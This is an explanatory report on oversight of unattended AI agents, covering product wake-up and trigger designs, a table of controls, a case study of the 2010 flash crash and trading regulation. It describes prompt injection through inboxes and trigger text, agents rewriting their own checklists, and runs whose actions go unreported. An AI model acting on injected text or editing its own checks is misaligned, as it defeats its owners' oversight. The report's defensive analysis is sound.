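# Oversight of Unattended AI Agents That Act on Schedules and Triggers

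## How unattended agents run and what changes when nobody is watching

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read email, run commands, edit files or buy things. In a supervised session, a person types a request, follows the work and approves or refuses the risky steps. An unattended agent starts and acts with no person present to approve or stop each step. Companies and individuals use such agents to sort bug reports overnight, investigate alerts from a monitoring system or monitor an inbox. Overseeing them means deciding which limits, tests, alarms and stops should take the absent person's place, and how strict they should be.

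An unattended run can start from a schedule, a trigger or a periodic wake-up. A schedule is a rule that starts the agent at set times, such as every night at 2:00. A trigger is an event that starts it, such as an arriving email, an alert or a changed record. A periodic wake-up is a timer that wakes a long-running agent to check for work. For oversight, these differ mostly in who decides when the agent runs. Whoever sets a schedule knows when and how often the agent will run. With a trigger, the person who sends the email or files the ticket decides, and usually supplies some of the text the agent will read. Wake-ups happen at predictable times but often have no fixed task, so the agent has to decide for itself whether anything needs doing.

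### One run, from timer to silence

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Its developers call its periodic wake-up a "heartbeat" and have documented it in enough detail to follow a run from start to finish.

According to OpenClaw's documentation, the timer fires every 30 minutes by default, or every hour if the user connects to Anthropic's models with an account login. The default sets no quiet hours, so a 30-minute timer wakes the agent 48 times a day. Before calling the model, the software skips the run if the user has restricted wake-ups to other hours, another scheduled job is in progress, or the agent's checklist (a small text file named HEARTBEAT.md) exists but is blank. If the checklist is missing, the run goes ahead and the model decides what to do.

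Next the agent loads its context. By default, it runs in its main session, the same conversation the user chats in, and loads the full history. By OpenClaw's estimate, that is around 100,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for a run in a fresh session. The software then sends a standing prompt in place of a user's message. The default prompt instructs the agent to read the checklist, follow it strictly, leave old tasks from earlier chats alone, and give a fixed "nothing to report" reply if nothing needs attention.

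OpenClaw's sample checklist begins with a quick scan of the inboxes for anything urgent. The agent therefore reads text that strangers wrote, in the same conversation that the user later resumes. Researchers have since run a controlled experiment on how this affects the agent's memory. Each wake-up is a full agent turn, so the agent can also act on what it reads. By default, the software aborts the turn after ten minutes, or sooner if wake-ups are less than ten minutes apart. This limits only the turn's length, so the agent could still send many emails before the turn ends.

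The last step in a run is the report, if there is one. When the agent's reply begins or ends with the "nothing to report" marker, the software removes the marker and discards any remaining text of 300 characters or fewer. It would therefore discard a short sentence about a file the agent had just changed. The web chat history also hides these exchanges, although the underlying transcript can keep them for a later audit. Even a real alert goes to no outside channel until the user names one, because the default destination is "none".

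This is meant to spare people 48 pointless messages a day, which is sensible, but it makes silence ambiguous. To the user, a wake-up that found nothing looks much like one that the software skipped, one that never happened because the computer was off, or one in which the agent did something and failed to report it. OpenClaw has a command that shows the last wake-up event, but someone has to remember to run it.

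The user can also have the agent rewrite its own checklist. OpenClaw suggests adding a line to the standing prompt that tells the agent to replace the list whenever it is out of date. The agent then edits the instructions for its own later runs, possibly during a run that nobody reviews.

### What a person's absence changes

The most detailed public account of permissions for unattended runs comes from Anthropic, which added a feature called routines to its coding agent, Claude Code, in April 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* (2026) defines a routine as an automation that a developer configures once and that then runs on a schedule, when another program calls it, or in response to an event. Anthropic has since renamed routines "scheduled tasks". They run on Anthropic's servers, so they keep working when the developer's laptop is closed.

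An unattended agent relies on standing permission, which is access that a person grants once during setup and the agent uses on every later run. In a supervised session, a person approves a particular email after seeing it, whereas the person setting up an unattended agent approves a whole class of actions in advance, for circumstances that have not yet arisen. Defaults matter here, and Anthropic's are broad. A new task includes every connector (a link to an outside service such as Slack) on the user's account, and the agent can use each one to write as well as read. Anthropic advises users to remove the connectors a task does not need. Otherwise, an agent set up to label bug reports can also use every other service connected to the account.

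In Anthropic's design, an agent started by a trigger treats the saved prompt as its assignment, but the prompt "can't act as approval or consent for actions during the run", because nobody is there to give it. When another program's call includes text, the software labels that text as untrusted data, and the agent is supposed to ignore any instructions in it unless the saved prompt provides for them. The distinction between an assignment and approval is easy to lose in a design like OpenClaw's, where the standing prompt takes the form of a user's message.

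A scheduled task in Claude Code acts through its author's accounts, so its code changes carry the author's GitHub identity and its Slack messages appear to come from the author. Colleagues who receive such a message cannot tell from the sender's name whether a person wrote it. With workspace agents, which businesses build inside ChatGPT, each person who runs the agent can sign in with their own account, or the agent can use a shared connection. For shared connections, OpenAI recommends a service account, which belongs to the system rather than to an individual, and warns against using a personal account.

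An unattended agent may still need an answer from a person. In Claude Code, a second model, called a classifier, judges proposed actions and allows or blocks most of those that would otherwise wait for approval. Some actions still prompt a person, and after repeated blocks the run stops until someone opens it and replies. xAI advises that its agent, Grok Bot, hand control of the computer to the user for passwords, two-factor codes and payment confirmations. If either agent needs a person at night and nobody is available, the job can sit half finished until morning.

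Failed runs can also tempt people to loosen an agent's permissions. Claude Code's default environment lets a task reach only a list of approved internet domains, and a request to any other address fails. When the person who set up the task finds the failure in the transcript the next day, they can add the missing domain or switch the environment to full, unrestricted access. Either change applies to every run from then on. Someone at the keyboard could have allowed the single request without changing the rule, but for an unattended task the only choice is to change the standing setting. Unrestricted access is tempting because it is the option that guarantees no more failures of this kind, though the settings page can't show how often people choose it for that reason.

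Finally, unattended agents can repeat mistakes. In a supervised session, a bad instruction tends to cause one or two wrong actions before the person objects. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes between six o'clock on Friday evening and nine on Monday morning runs 126 times. Anthropic rejects schedules more frequent than hourly, which would halve that number. Each event from GitHub, the site where developers store and review code, starts a separate session, so a run has no record of the identical error in the run before it. The person who wrote the instruction may not spot the problem quickly from the list of past runs, because "Succeeded" means only that the session ended without Claude Code reporting a failure. Blocked requests and unfinished work appear only in the transcript, and people who deploy agents have reported runs that fail silently in this way.

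### How current products handle approval

Makers of the other widely used products mostly combine human approval for certain kinds of action with an automatic check before any other action.

Meta launched Muse, its personal agent, on 8 September 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as more proactive and longer-running than a typical chatbot, with a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and, as The Paypers reports, asks for approval before steps such as sending a message or completing a purchase. Other safeguards do not depend on the user. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta's engineers designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack through the data it reads. The agent never sees real credentials, and all its contact with the outside world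 passes through Sentinel, a component it cannot override. Sheasha, a Meta vice president, acknowledges that when staff tried early versions on their own inboxes and calendars, it "didn't always work out as planned".

OpenAI's dots, which arrived three weeks later, are "always-on" agents inside ChatGPT, each with its own cloud computer. The user gives a dot goals and defines what it may do alone, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts. In the background, a dot looks for ways to help by reading the user's connected apps with read-only tools. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes OpenAI's example of a tester whose dot noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it after the tester approved. Separating reading from acting puts the human decision at the point where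 something leaves the account, but it does nothing about hostile text that the dot reads. On the day dots launched, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) also announced automations triggered by changes in a connected app.

The default for workspace agents is stricter. They ask a person before every write action, meaning any action that changes something in a connected app. Authors can change the setting to "Never ask" for some apps. An agent that runs at 2:00 in the morning and always asks will stop at its first write, while "Never ask" lets it finish without a person's approval. ChatGPT's older agent mode has the same problem, because one of the safeguards OpenAI lists is a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise on certain sites, which a sleeping user cannot do. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents, also supports event triggers.

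Grok Bot relies most on automatic checks. According to xAI's *Use Grok Bot*, the Auto Review feature checks each action before it happens, and most actions then proceed without asking the user. Only the user's own messages count as requests, not text in emails or on web pages. xAI cautions that Auto Review is itself a model and should not replace narrow permissions, and that an approval does not undo work the agent has already completed.

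By contrast, Mistral sells its Work product as "delegation with supervision". Mistral's *Safety and approvals* requires the agent to stop and ask before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. An unattended agent cannot follow that rule and still finish most of its jobs.

All of this information comes from the makers or from coverage of their launches. It is good evidence of what the settings are, but it includes no error rates, so it does not show how often Sentinel, Auto Review or Anthropic's classifier lets a harmful action through.

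### The controls, by when they act

Approval is one of several controls, and most of the others don't require a person to be present when the agent acts. The controls are easiest to tell apart by when they apply. The examples in the table use an imaginary agent that emails reminders about overdue invoices every night at 2:00.

| Control | When it acts | What it does | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
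| Pre-action check | Before an action | Tests each action automatically before it takes effect | Refuses an email to any address outside the customer file |
| Throttle | Before an action | Limits how many actions the agent may take in a given time | Allows 20 emails an hour |
| Hard cap | Before an action | Refuses all actions beyond a fixed total, such as money spent or records changed | Refuses the 201st email until a person resets the count |
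| Circuit breaker | During a run | Pauses the agent automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold | Pauses if one email in 20 bounces |
| Kill switch | During a run | Stops the system at once and cancels its pending actions | Halts the agent and empties the outgoing queue |
| Reconciliation check | After a run | Compares what the system sent out with what its owner asked it to do | Matches the emails sent against the list of overdue invoices |
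| Dead-man's switch | When a run fails to happen | Raises an alarm or stops the system when an expected signal does not arrive | Alerts the owner if no completion notice has come by 3:00 |

("Circuit breaker" is also the name of a method for training models to refuse harmful requests, which has nothing to do with this one.)

A throttle and a hard cap look similar but fail differently. If a fault kept the invoice agent sending emails throughout that 63-hour weekend, a throttle of 20 an hour would still let 1,260 out. The throttle gives somebody time to notice the fault, but that helps little if nobody is looking. A hard cap would stop the agent after 200 emails, but it would also stop it in a month when more than 200 customers really were late.

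Existing products contain pieces of this list, often under other names. Anthropic has a throttle that limits how many GitHub events can start runs in an hour. It drops events above the limit, so this control against too much activity causes missed runs. Its rule that halts a run after repeated blocks works as a circuit breaker. The on/off switch for a scheduled task prevents later runs by pausing the schedule, but it falls short of a kill switch because anything a run has already set in motion must be cancelled separately.

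The start and end of a run get less attention than the middle. A "Succeeded" label is not a reconciliation check, because nothing has compared the result with the assignment. The agent's own summary is a weak substitute, since a misunderstanding that spoiled the work can spoil the summary too. Some runs never start. Anthropic's local version of scheduled tasks runs only while the app is open and the computer is awake. The cloud version skips runs when the author's GitHub connection has expired, and turns itself off after 72 hours. If the agent's job is to look for problems, a week in which it never ran can look the same as one in which it found nothing. A dead-man's switch therefore has to run outside the agent, on a machine that keeps checking for the agent's signal even when the agent's own machine is off.

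People who write about these controls usually compare unattended agents to automated trading. Trading firms have for decades let programs send orders on standing instructions, far faster than anyone could approve them one at a time. A faulty program will repeat its error until something stops it, and in 2012 one cost Knight Capital, an American trading firm, more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Regulators investigated the worst failures, published almost minute-by-minute accounts, and then made some of the controls in the table compulsory. There is no record of that depth yet for unattended AI agents. An important difference is that software can check an order's price and quantity against a limit, whereas the harm in an email may lie entirely in its wording or in who receives it.

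## Case report: the flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) note in *The Flash Crash* that no economic or company news could explain the fall. Unlike Knight Capital's faulty program, the automated sell order at the centre of the crash worked as its owner had set it up, so the case is relevant to agents that follow their instructions in conditions nobody planned for.

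The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. An investor who owns many shares can sell E-minis as insurance, because the sale earns money if the index falls. E-minis trade only on one exchange, which CME Group runs from Chicago. Two American regulators investigated the crash: the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares. Times below are in New York time.

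### A sell order with no limit on price or time

Worries about Europe had already unsettled the markets when, at 2:32 p.m., the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. According to the regulators' joint report, which *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues) quotes at length, the program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell about 900 in the next.

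A rule like this is supposed to keep a large order from swamping the market by making the program sell less when trading is slow and more when trading is heavy. That works only if heavy trading means that many people want to buy and keep what the program is selling.

Many of the early buyers were fast trading firms, which buy and resell within seconds or minutes and avoid holding much at any time. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 most active of these accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and that slower market makers never held more than 1,500. The fast firms therefore soon had to resell what they had bought, often to one another. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) call this "hot potato" trading in an earlier version of the study. Every resale added to the trading volume, which raised the program's quota for the next minute, so the program sold more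 contracts for the fast firms to resell.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose the market would trade 10,000 contracts a minute without the program, and each contract the program sells changes hands five times within the minute, including the program's own sale. In the first minute the program sells 900 contracts, which adds 4,500 to the volume. Its next quota is 9% of the 14,500 total, or 1,305, and the one after that is 1,487. The pace levels off at about 1,640 a minute, over 80% above where it started. If each contract changed hands twelve times, the pace would keep rising, because every contract sold would add 1.08 contracts to the next quota.

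On 6 May, the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, or roughly 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 by 2:51, at more than twice that pace. If Waddell & Reed had spread the order evenly over the 88 minutes left before the stock market closed, the program would have sold about 850 a minute.

Meanwhile, standing offers to buy E-minis fell from about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon and 15,000 by 2:40, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, an October 2010 speech by Gregg Berman, an SEC official who worked on the investigation. Some four minutes later, about 1,000 remained, and the price had dropped by more than 5%.

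The offers further from the current price, which a large seller would need once it had used up the nearest ones, vanished. Anyone watching the usual signs of a healthy market could have missed this. Berman reports that the number of offers very close to the current price stayed stable through most of the afternoon, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices stayed narrow even as prices fell.

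### The five-second pause in futures

At 2:45:28, a circuit breaker on CME Group's exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Many investors leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level, and one such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The circuit breaker pauses trading when a chain of these sales would move the E-mini by more than six index points. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets a new starting price.

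When trading in the E-mini resumed, buyers were bidding 1,056.50. In testimony that month, CME Group reported that the price then rose more than 40 points in three minutes, to 1,097. By 2:55 it had returned to its pre-crash level.

CME Group credits the pause for the recovery, arguing that it gave traders time to enter the orders the market lacked. Aldrich and colleagues are less sure. They found that the public feed of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, fell further and further behind during the crash. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began labelling the old trades as delayed, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Firms may have returned to the market because they could again tell old prices from new ones. The researchers call this finding preliminary and accept that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient.

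The five-second pause, which ended at 2:45:33, did not change the sell program's instructions, and the program went on to sell more than half of its order during the recovery. If the pause helped, it did so by bringing buyers back, which did not require anyone at the exchange to identify the seller responsible.

CME Group argues that a longer stop in futures trading would have sent investors looking for protection to the share markets, which might not have coped. CME Group earns its money from futures trading and so has an interest in this argument, but it is plausible because the share markets were in a bad state by then.

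### Why buyers disappeared from individual shares

The worst prices in individual shares came after the E-mini had started to recover. Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Shares could trade at one cent because some firms kept placeholder offers in the market at absurd prices they never expected anyone to accept, and these were the only offers left when the real ones disappeared.

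SEC staff interviewed trading firms, brokers, fund managers and exchanges through the summer to find out why the real offers had disappeared. At the peak they held three or four interviews a day, each several hours long. According to Berman, firms said they cut back or stopped trading because prices were moving too fast and they were hitting their own limits on how much they could hold, risk or lose. They also couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real. They couldn't trade safely on wrong data, and many didn't want to keep trading even if the data were right.

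The trading firms' limits were hard caps and circuit breakers that a careful firm should have, and they worked. A firm that stopped trading avoided buying at a bad price, but it also withdrew its offers to buy, so the next seller got a worse price and more firms reached their limits.

Berman's example is the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, whose shares were down 23% one minute and 36% the next. Almost 500,000 shares changed hands in the minute of the low. Berman said a "mere $25MM" of buying was needed at the 23% discount, but the market as a whole did not supply it. Anyone who had bought at the low would have gained more than 25% within five minutes.

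Berman compared the firms to a crowd in a stadium. Everyone can see the field if they all stand or all sit, but if half stand and half sit, the result is "a mess". Many firms had their own trading pauses, which began at different times and worked in different ways. Exchanges have since adopted common halts for single shares and for the whole market.

### The dispute over the cause

The CFTC and SEC published their joint *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* on 30 September 2010. It attributes the crash to the large sell order arriving in a market that was already volatile and short of buyers.

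CME Group replied the next day that the order was a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume. In the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales. More than half of the order went through while prices were rising.

The small percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. A quota based on the previous minute's volume produces a smaller share whenever trading is speeding up. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the old figure is 4.5% of the new one. The total also includes every resale among the fast firms, including some resales of the program's own contracts. It is more informative to compare the order with what the market could absorb. The program had sold 35,000 contracts by 2:45, while the fast firms and market makers together never held more than 6,000.

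A better objection is that the program's individual sales didn't coincide with every price move. Berman accepts this, but answers that the order worked through its effect on other traders, which took several minutes to spread. He cites the CFTC's second-by-second analysis of their behaviour.

That analysis grew into the study by Kirilenko and colleagues, who sorted more than 15,000 accounts by how they traded over four days. In the minutes before the crash, investors making large one-way sales sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors making large one-way purchases bought, a gap several times what the fast firms were willing to hold. The fast firms traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the days before it, but the 2010 version still concluded that they made the fall worse. The study supports the regulators' account but is not independent of it, because all four researchers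 had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors and their early results fed into the joint report. Their data also cover only completed trades, so they leave out cancelled orders.

This gap became important in April 2015, when the CFTC charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) describes a program that kept several very large sell orders on display, at least three price steps above the best selling price so that nobody would accept them. On 6 May it ran continuously from 12:17 until 2:40. By the CFTC's count, its orders made up 20% to 29% of all offers to sell, and the program changed or replaced them more than 19,000 times.

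Sarao cancelled those orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, but kept placing and cancelling others by hand until 2:45. The complaint alleges only that his conduct "contributed to" the conditions behind the crash. In November 2016, Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud and, in a proposed settlement, admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including 6 May (CFTC, 2016). These admissions establish that he broke the law that day, but not how much of the fall he caused. The complaint also alleges that he ran the program on at least 442 trading days. Only one of those days had a flash crash, so the spoofing can't have been enough by itself to cause it.

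Aldrich and colleagues tested the CFTC's theory using the displayed orders, including those that were later cancelled. If Sarao's orders pushed prices down, a surplus of sell offers several steps from the current price should generally precede a fall. They found little or no such relationship on the days they examined, judged it "highly unlikely" that he caused the crash, and sided with the joint report. But they conceded that if other firms' programs were reacting to orders that far from the current price, nobody could now rule out an effect.

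Another possible explanation is that the links between markets failed. Traders normally buy a share where it is cheaper and sell it where it is more expensive, which keeps prices in line across exchanges. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, offer what they call "suggestive evidence" that this activity broke down, leaving the large seller dependent on the buyers in a single market. According to INSEAD Knowledge's summary of the work, the shares whose prices first fell out of line were also the first to crash. The breakdown could be a separate cause, or it could be how the pressure from the sell order caused the crash.

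The joint report's account is the best supported of these, because studies of completed trades and studies of displayed orders are both consistent with it. However, this evidence does not show that the market would have stayed calm without the order.

### What the records could settle

Nobody can replay 6 May without a particular order to show that it caused the crash. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* calls the question of Sarao's guilt for the crash "pointless" for this reason, and the same reasoning applies to Waddell & Reed's program. Aldrich and colleagues add that outside researchers can't see the code of the trading programs active that day. Their simulation produces a crash from a large sell order under conditions like those of 6 May, which makes the joint report's account plausible, but they acknowledge that other explanations could fit as well.

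The records were also hard to assemble. The CFTC had the futures data within a few weeks, because a single exchange held all of it. For shares, every exchange used its own formats and conventions, and a dedicated SEC team needed three months to build one database. People who knew the systems warned Berman's team that nobody could reconstruct the day to the millisecond, because the records had too many delays and uncertainties. The team mostly worked minute by minute instead.

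That was enough to establish that the shortage of buyers in shares followed the one in futures, but it is far too coarse to show whether a five-second pause or a change in the labelling of late trades reversed the market's fall. Aldrich and colleagues used millisecond data for the E-mini and SPY and still couldn't separate the effects of the two.

At the outset, the investigators expected to hear in interviews that firms had withdrawn because the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in particular shares, or because other exchanges stopped sending orders to one of its markets. Both had happened at about the right time, but the firms that withdrew generally said that neither had stopped them from trading. With trading records alone, the investigators would have seen offers disappear just as these disruptions occurred, and might have accepted the wrong explanation. However, the firms were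 recalling a frightening afternoon weeks or months later, and had reason to describe their withdrawal as prudent.

In May 2010 the SEC had proposed a consolidated audit trail, a single record of orders across all the share markets. Berman argued that with one in place, he could have given his speech months earlier, since his team had spent three months on the database. He also expected that building the audit trail would make the markets sturdier, because firms would have to fix their own systems along the way. He based this on his years of installing risk systems at banks and funds, where clients told him of similar benefits, though he thought his audience would doubt it.

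The records of unattended agents are scattered in much the same way. For the agent that sends invoice reminders at 2:00 a.m., the maker has the transcript, the email provider has the messages and the accounting system has the payments. If their clocks or customer numbers don't match, the owner may be unable to tell whether a reminder went out before or after the customer paid. A shared record with a common clock and a run number on every action would show which came first. To explain why the agent sent the reminder, the owner would also need the text it had read and the instructions and permissions in force at the time.

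### Controls that do not depend on the cause

Whatever caused the crash, the 9% rule was a poor way to limit the program's selling. It capped the program's share of trading but not the number of contracts it could sell in a minute, so the program could sell faster as trading volume rose. An agent that answers customer emails would have the same flaw if its owner allowed it one reply for every ten messages received. If its replies triggered automatic responses, those responses would raise its quota. A fixed limit of 20 replies an hour would stay the same however many messages arrived.

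The sell program also had no lowest acceptable price. But if the market had kept falling, such a limit would have stopped the program with the fund only partly hedged. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether stopping early is worse than selling at very low prices, and arrange for the program to alert a person if it stops.

The vanishing offers show that a circuit breaker can miss a failure if it measures the wrong thing. One triggered only by the gap between buying and selling prices would not have tripped during much of the decline. The invoice agent's circuit breaker, which pauses the agent if one email in 20 bounces, could miss an error in a similar way. If the agent sent demands to customers who had already paid, the emails would not bounce because the addresses would be valid. Counting the reminders sent to customers with no balance due would catch the error.

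The interview evidence also holds regardless of what started the fall, because it concerns what firms did once prices were already dropping. A stop that is safe for one firm can hurt others that rely on that firm to keep working. Pausing the invoice agent for a night does little harm, but when an agent that sorts security alerts is paused, the alerts pile up, and if several agents pause for the same reason, nobody may be sorting them. Whoever sets the stop should also decide who or what takes over the work, particularly where many agents react to one event.

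The case for a brief pause imposed from outside is weaker, because it depends on which explanation of the recovery is correct. On 6 May, E-mini trading paused once and the market recovered once, and the data feed changed at nearly the same moment. Only comparing many halts with similar price falls in which trading continued could show whether pausing helps.

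## Rules for automated trading compared with rules for AI agents

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom legally require firms that send orders by computer to have many of the controls that an unattended agent might need, including limits, alerts and stops. AI agents outside finance face few binding rules, and most of the official guidance on them is voluntary.

A rule is good evidence of what regulators judged necessary, but much weaker evidence that a control works, because firms may break the rule or comply with limits too loose to help. The American rule on automated orders was already in force when Knight Capital lost $460 million, and the SEC later found that Knight had broken it.

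### The American rule: limits in the broker's hands

Only members and subscribers can send orders directly to an exchange, so most investors trade through a broker with access. Some brokers used to let customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identification code, without checking the orders first. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) ended this practice by adopting Rule 15c3-5, better known as the Market Access Rule. The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, before the flash crash, and issued the final version six months after the crash.

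The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), first requires a broker with market access to establish, document and maintain controls "reasonably designed" to manage the financial, regulatory and other risks of that access. More specific clauses follow this general duty.

The capital clause requires the broker to set credit or capital thresholds in advance, both for each customer and for itself, and to reject any order that would exceed them. If a customer's threshold is $10 million and their orders already total $9.8 million, the broker's software must reject another order for $300,000, however sensible it looks. The threshold applies to the customer's orders in aggregate, so the customer cannot get around it by spreading them over several exchanges. Where appropriate, the broker must also set narrower thresholds, such as for a single share or industry.

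To catch mistakes, another clause requires the broker to reject orders whose price or size falls outside appropriate bounds, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker can test orders one at a time or together over a short period. Testing them together helps catch a faulty program whose orders may each look normal. The SEC evidently thought this clause especially important, since brokers that only pass orders between markets on an exchange's behalf must still check for errors, even though they are exempt from the rest of the rule for that work.

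Under the regulatory clause, the broker must block orders that do not meet legal conditions and orders from anyone who is not allowed to trade the security in question. Only people and accounts that the broker has approved in advance may use its trading systems. Surveillance staff must receive reports of completed trades immediately, which is the closest the rule comes to live monitoring. The rule does not require anyone to watch orders as they go out, does not require firms to test new software before using it, and does not mention a kill switch.

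All these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer cannot raise its own limit. An AI agent that could edit the file containing its own spending limit would fail this test. The rule has one exception, for a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final investor better than the first broker does. The first broker may assign specific regulatory checks to that customer by written contract, but it must keep control of the financial limits and remains responsible for all the controls.

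Finally, the broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply and that the review took place. FINRA, which supervises American brokers under the SEC's oversight, explains in its *Market Access Rule* that periodic tests of the controls are the basis for this certificate. The certificate makes it hard for a chief executive to claim that the controls were someone else's responsibility, but it need not record how many bad orders the controls stopped or missed.

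The rule also lets brokers set every number themselves, provided the thresholds are "appropriate". A single figure for everyone would make little sense, because a threshold that suits a large bank would be useless for a small firm. But a broker can set a threshold so high that a faulty program does great damage before reaching it. The SEC can argue that the threshold was not appropriate, but only after the money has been lost.

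### The European standard: tests, limits and a kill switch

The European equivalent is much more detailed, especially about people. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the industry calls RTS 6 (regulatory technical standard 6), has applied to investment firms that trade by algorithm since January 2018. The United Kingdom kept it after leaving the EU.

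A firm cannot avoid RTS 6 by having a trader approve each order. If a computer chose the price, quantity or timing, the trade counts as algorithmic even when a person authorised it, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. ESMA calls the briefing a "nonbinding convergence tool", but national regulators are likely to follow it when they inspect firms.

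Before an algorithm goes live, the firm must test it in a separate environment to check that it does not behave in unintended ways and that it still works in stressed markets. The firm must also check that the algorithm communicates correctly with each exchange's systems. A person designated by senior management then authorises the launch, and later each substantial update. For each material change to the software, the firm records what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it.

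ESMA also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. This warning applies to any system people adjust often. ESMA says firms should consider retesting after changes such as retraining a machine-learning component, replacing a data supplier or changing an alert threshold.

RTS 6 also requires "controlled deployment", which means the firm must set limits in advance on the number of securities the algorithm trades, the number of exchanges it uses, the price, value and number of its orders, and the size of its positions. According to the regulation's introductory notes, these limits should be cautious and the firm should monitor a new algorithm more intensively. The same applies to an algorithm that has worked well in another market, because the new market is a different environment.

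Once the algorithm is running, every order must pass several pre-action checks. Price collars block orders outside a set range. Other checks limit the value and size of each order and the number of messages the firm can send to an exchange, including changes and cancellations. RTS 6 also requires "repeated automated execution throttles", which count how many times the firm has applied a strategy. After a set number, the system shuts down until a designated member of staff restarts it. Despite the name, this works more like the invoice agent's 200-email cap, which also needs a person to reset it, than like a throttle.

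ESMA's briefing distinguishes between hard and soft blocks. A soft block warns the trader that an order is approaching a limit, and the trader can dismiss the warning, preferably through a deliberate step such as entering the order again. Traders cannot override a hard block themselves, even with a colleague's consent, and may not evade it by splitting the order into smaller ones. RTS 6 lets a firm send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, for a specific trade, after the risk department has verified it and a designated person has authorised it.

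A limit on the size of each order does not stop a program from placing too many orders. Suppose a program must buy 10,000 shares in pieces of 100, and the firm allows no order above 500 shares. If the program fails to track its total and keeps buying, every piece passes the check. ESMA expects firms to compare the running total with the original order, which would stop the program in this example after its hundredth piece.

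RTS 6 requires a firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges in an emergency. To stop one faulty program without cancelling everybody's orders, the firm has to know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order. Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, so the firm also needs a plan for managing the resulting positions. That plan must let the firm shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and must consider what happens if staff are unavailable.

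The firm must compare its own trading logs with the records of exchanges, brokers and clearing firms, and must do so in real time if they provide the information in real time. High-frequency firms must also keep a detailed record of every order for five years, including a field that identifies the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. A Slack message from a scheduled task in Claude Code does not show whether a person or the agent was responsible for the decision behind it.

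Once a year, the firm assesses itself against the whole standard. The risk department writes a validation report, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. The assessment includes testing the firm's systems at twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months. If messages peaked at 40,000 a second, the firm must test at 80,000. That margin is sensible for ordinary growth, although a runaway program could exceed it.

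A separate standard, RTS 7, requires exchanges and other trading venues to limit how many orders per second each member can send, and to have mechanisms for dealing with extreme price swings. If a firm's own throttle fails, the venue's limit still applies, and the firm cannot switch it off.

### A person on duty whenever orders go out

The live monitoring requirement is the part of RTS 6 most directly relevant to unattended agents. A firm must monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time "during the hours it is sending orders". Both the trader in charge of the algorithm and the risk department, or another control team that does not answer to the trader, must do this monitoring. ESMA would not accept the head of the trading desk as independent, nor would it accept an IT department, which lacks the authority and tools to challenge a trader.

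Exchanges and regulators must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, and the firm must periodically test its contact procedures, including those for nights and weekends. The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. It must also alert staff when one of the firm's algorithms triggers an exchange's circuit breaker.

These rules assume that someone is on duty whenever orders go out. A trading algorithm under RTS 6 can send thousands of orders that nobody approved, but people who understand it are there to stop it. When an AI agent starts running at 2:00 while its owner sleeps, no such person is on duty.

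Even with staff on duty, a fast program can lose a lot of money in five seconds. Knight lost an average of about $170,000 a second. At that rate, a firm would lose $850,000 before a five-second alert arrived, and another $20 million for every two minutes staff then spent finding the cause. Monitoring can shorten a failure like Knight's, but only a limit that acts before an order is sent can keep the loss small, and RTS 6 requires both.

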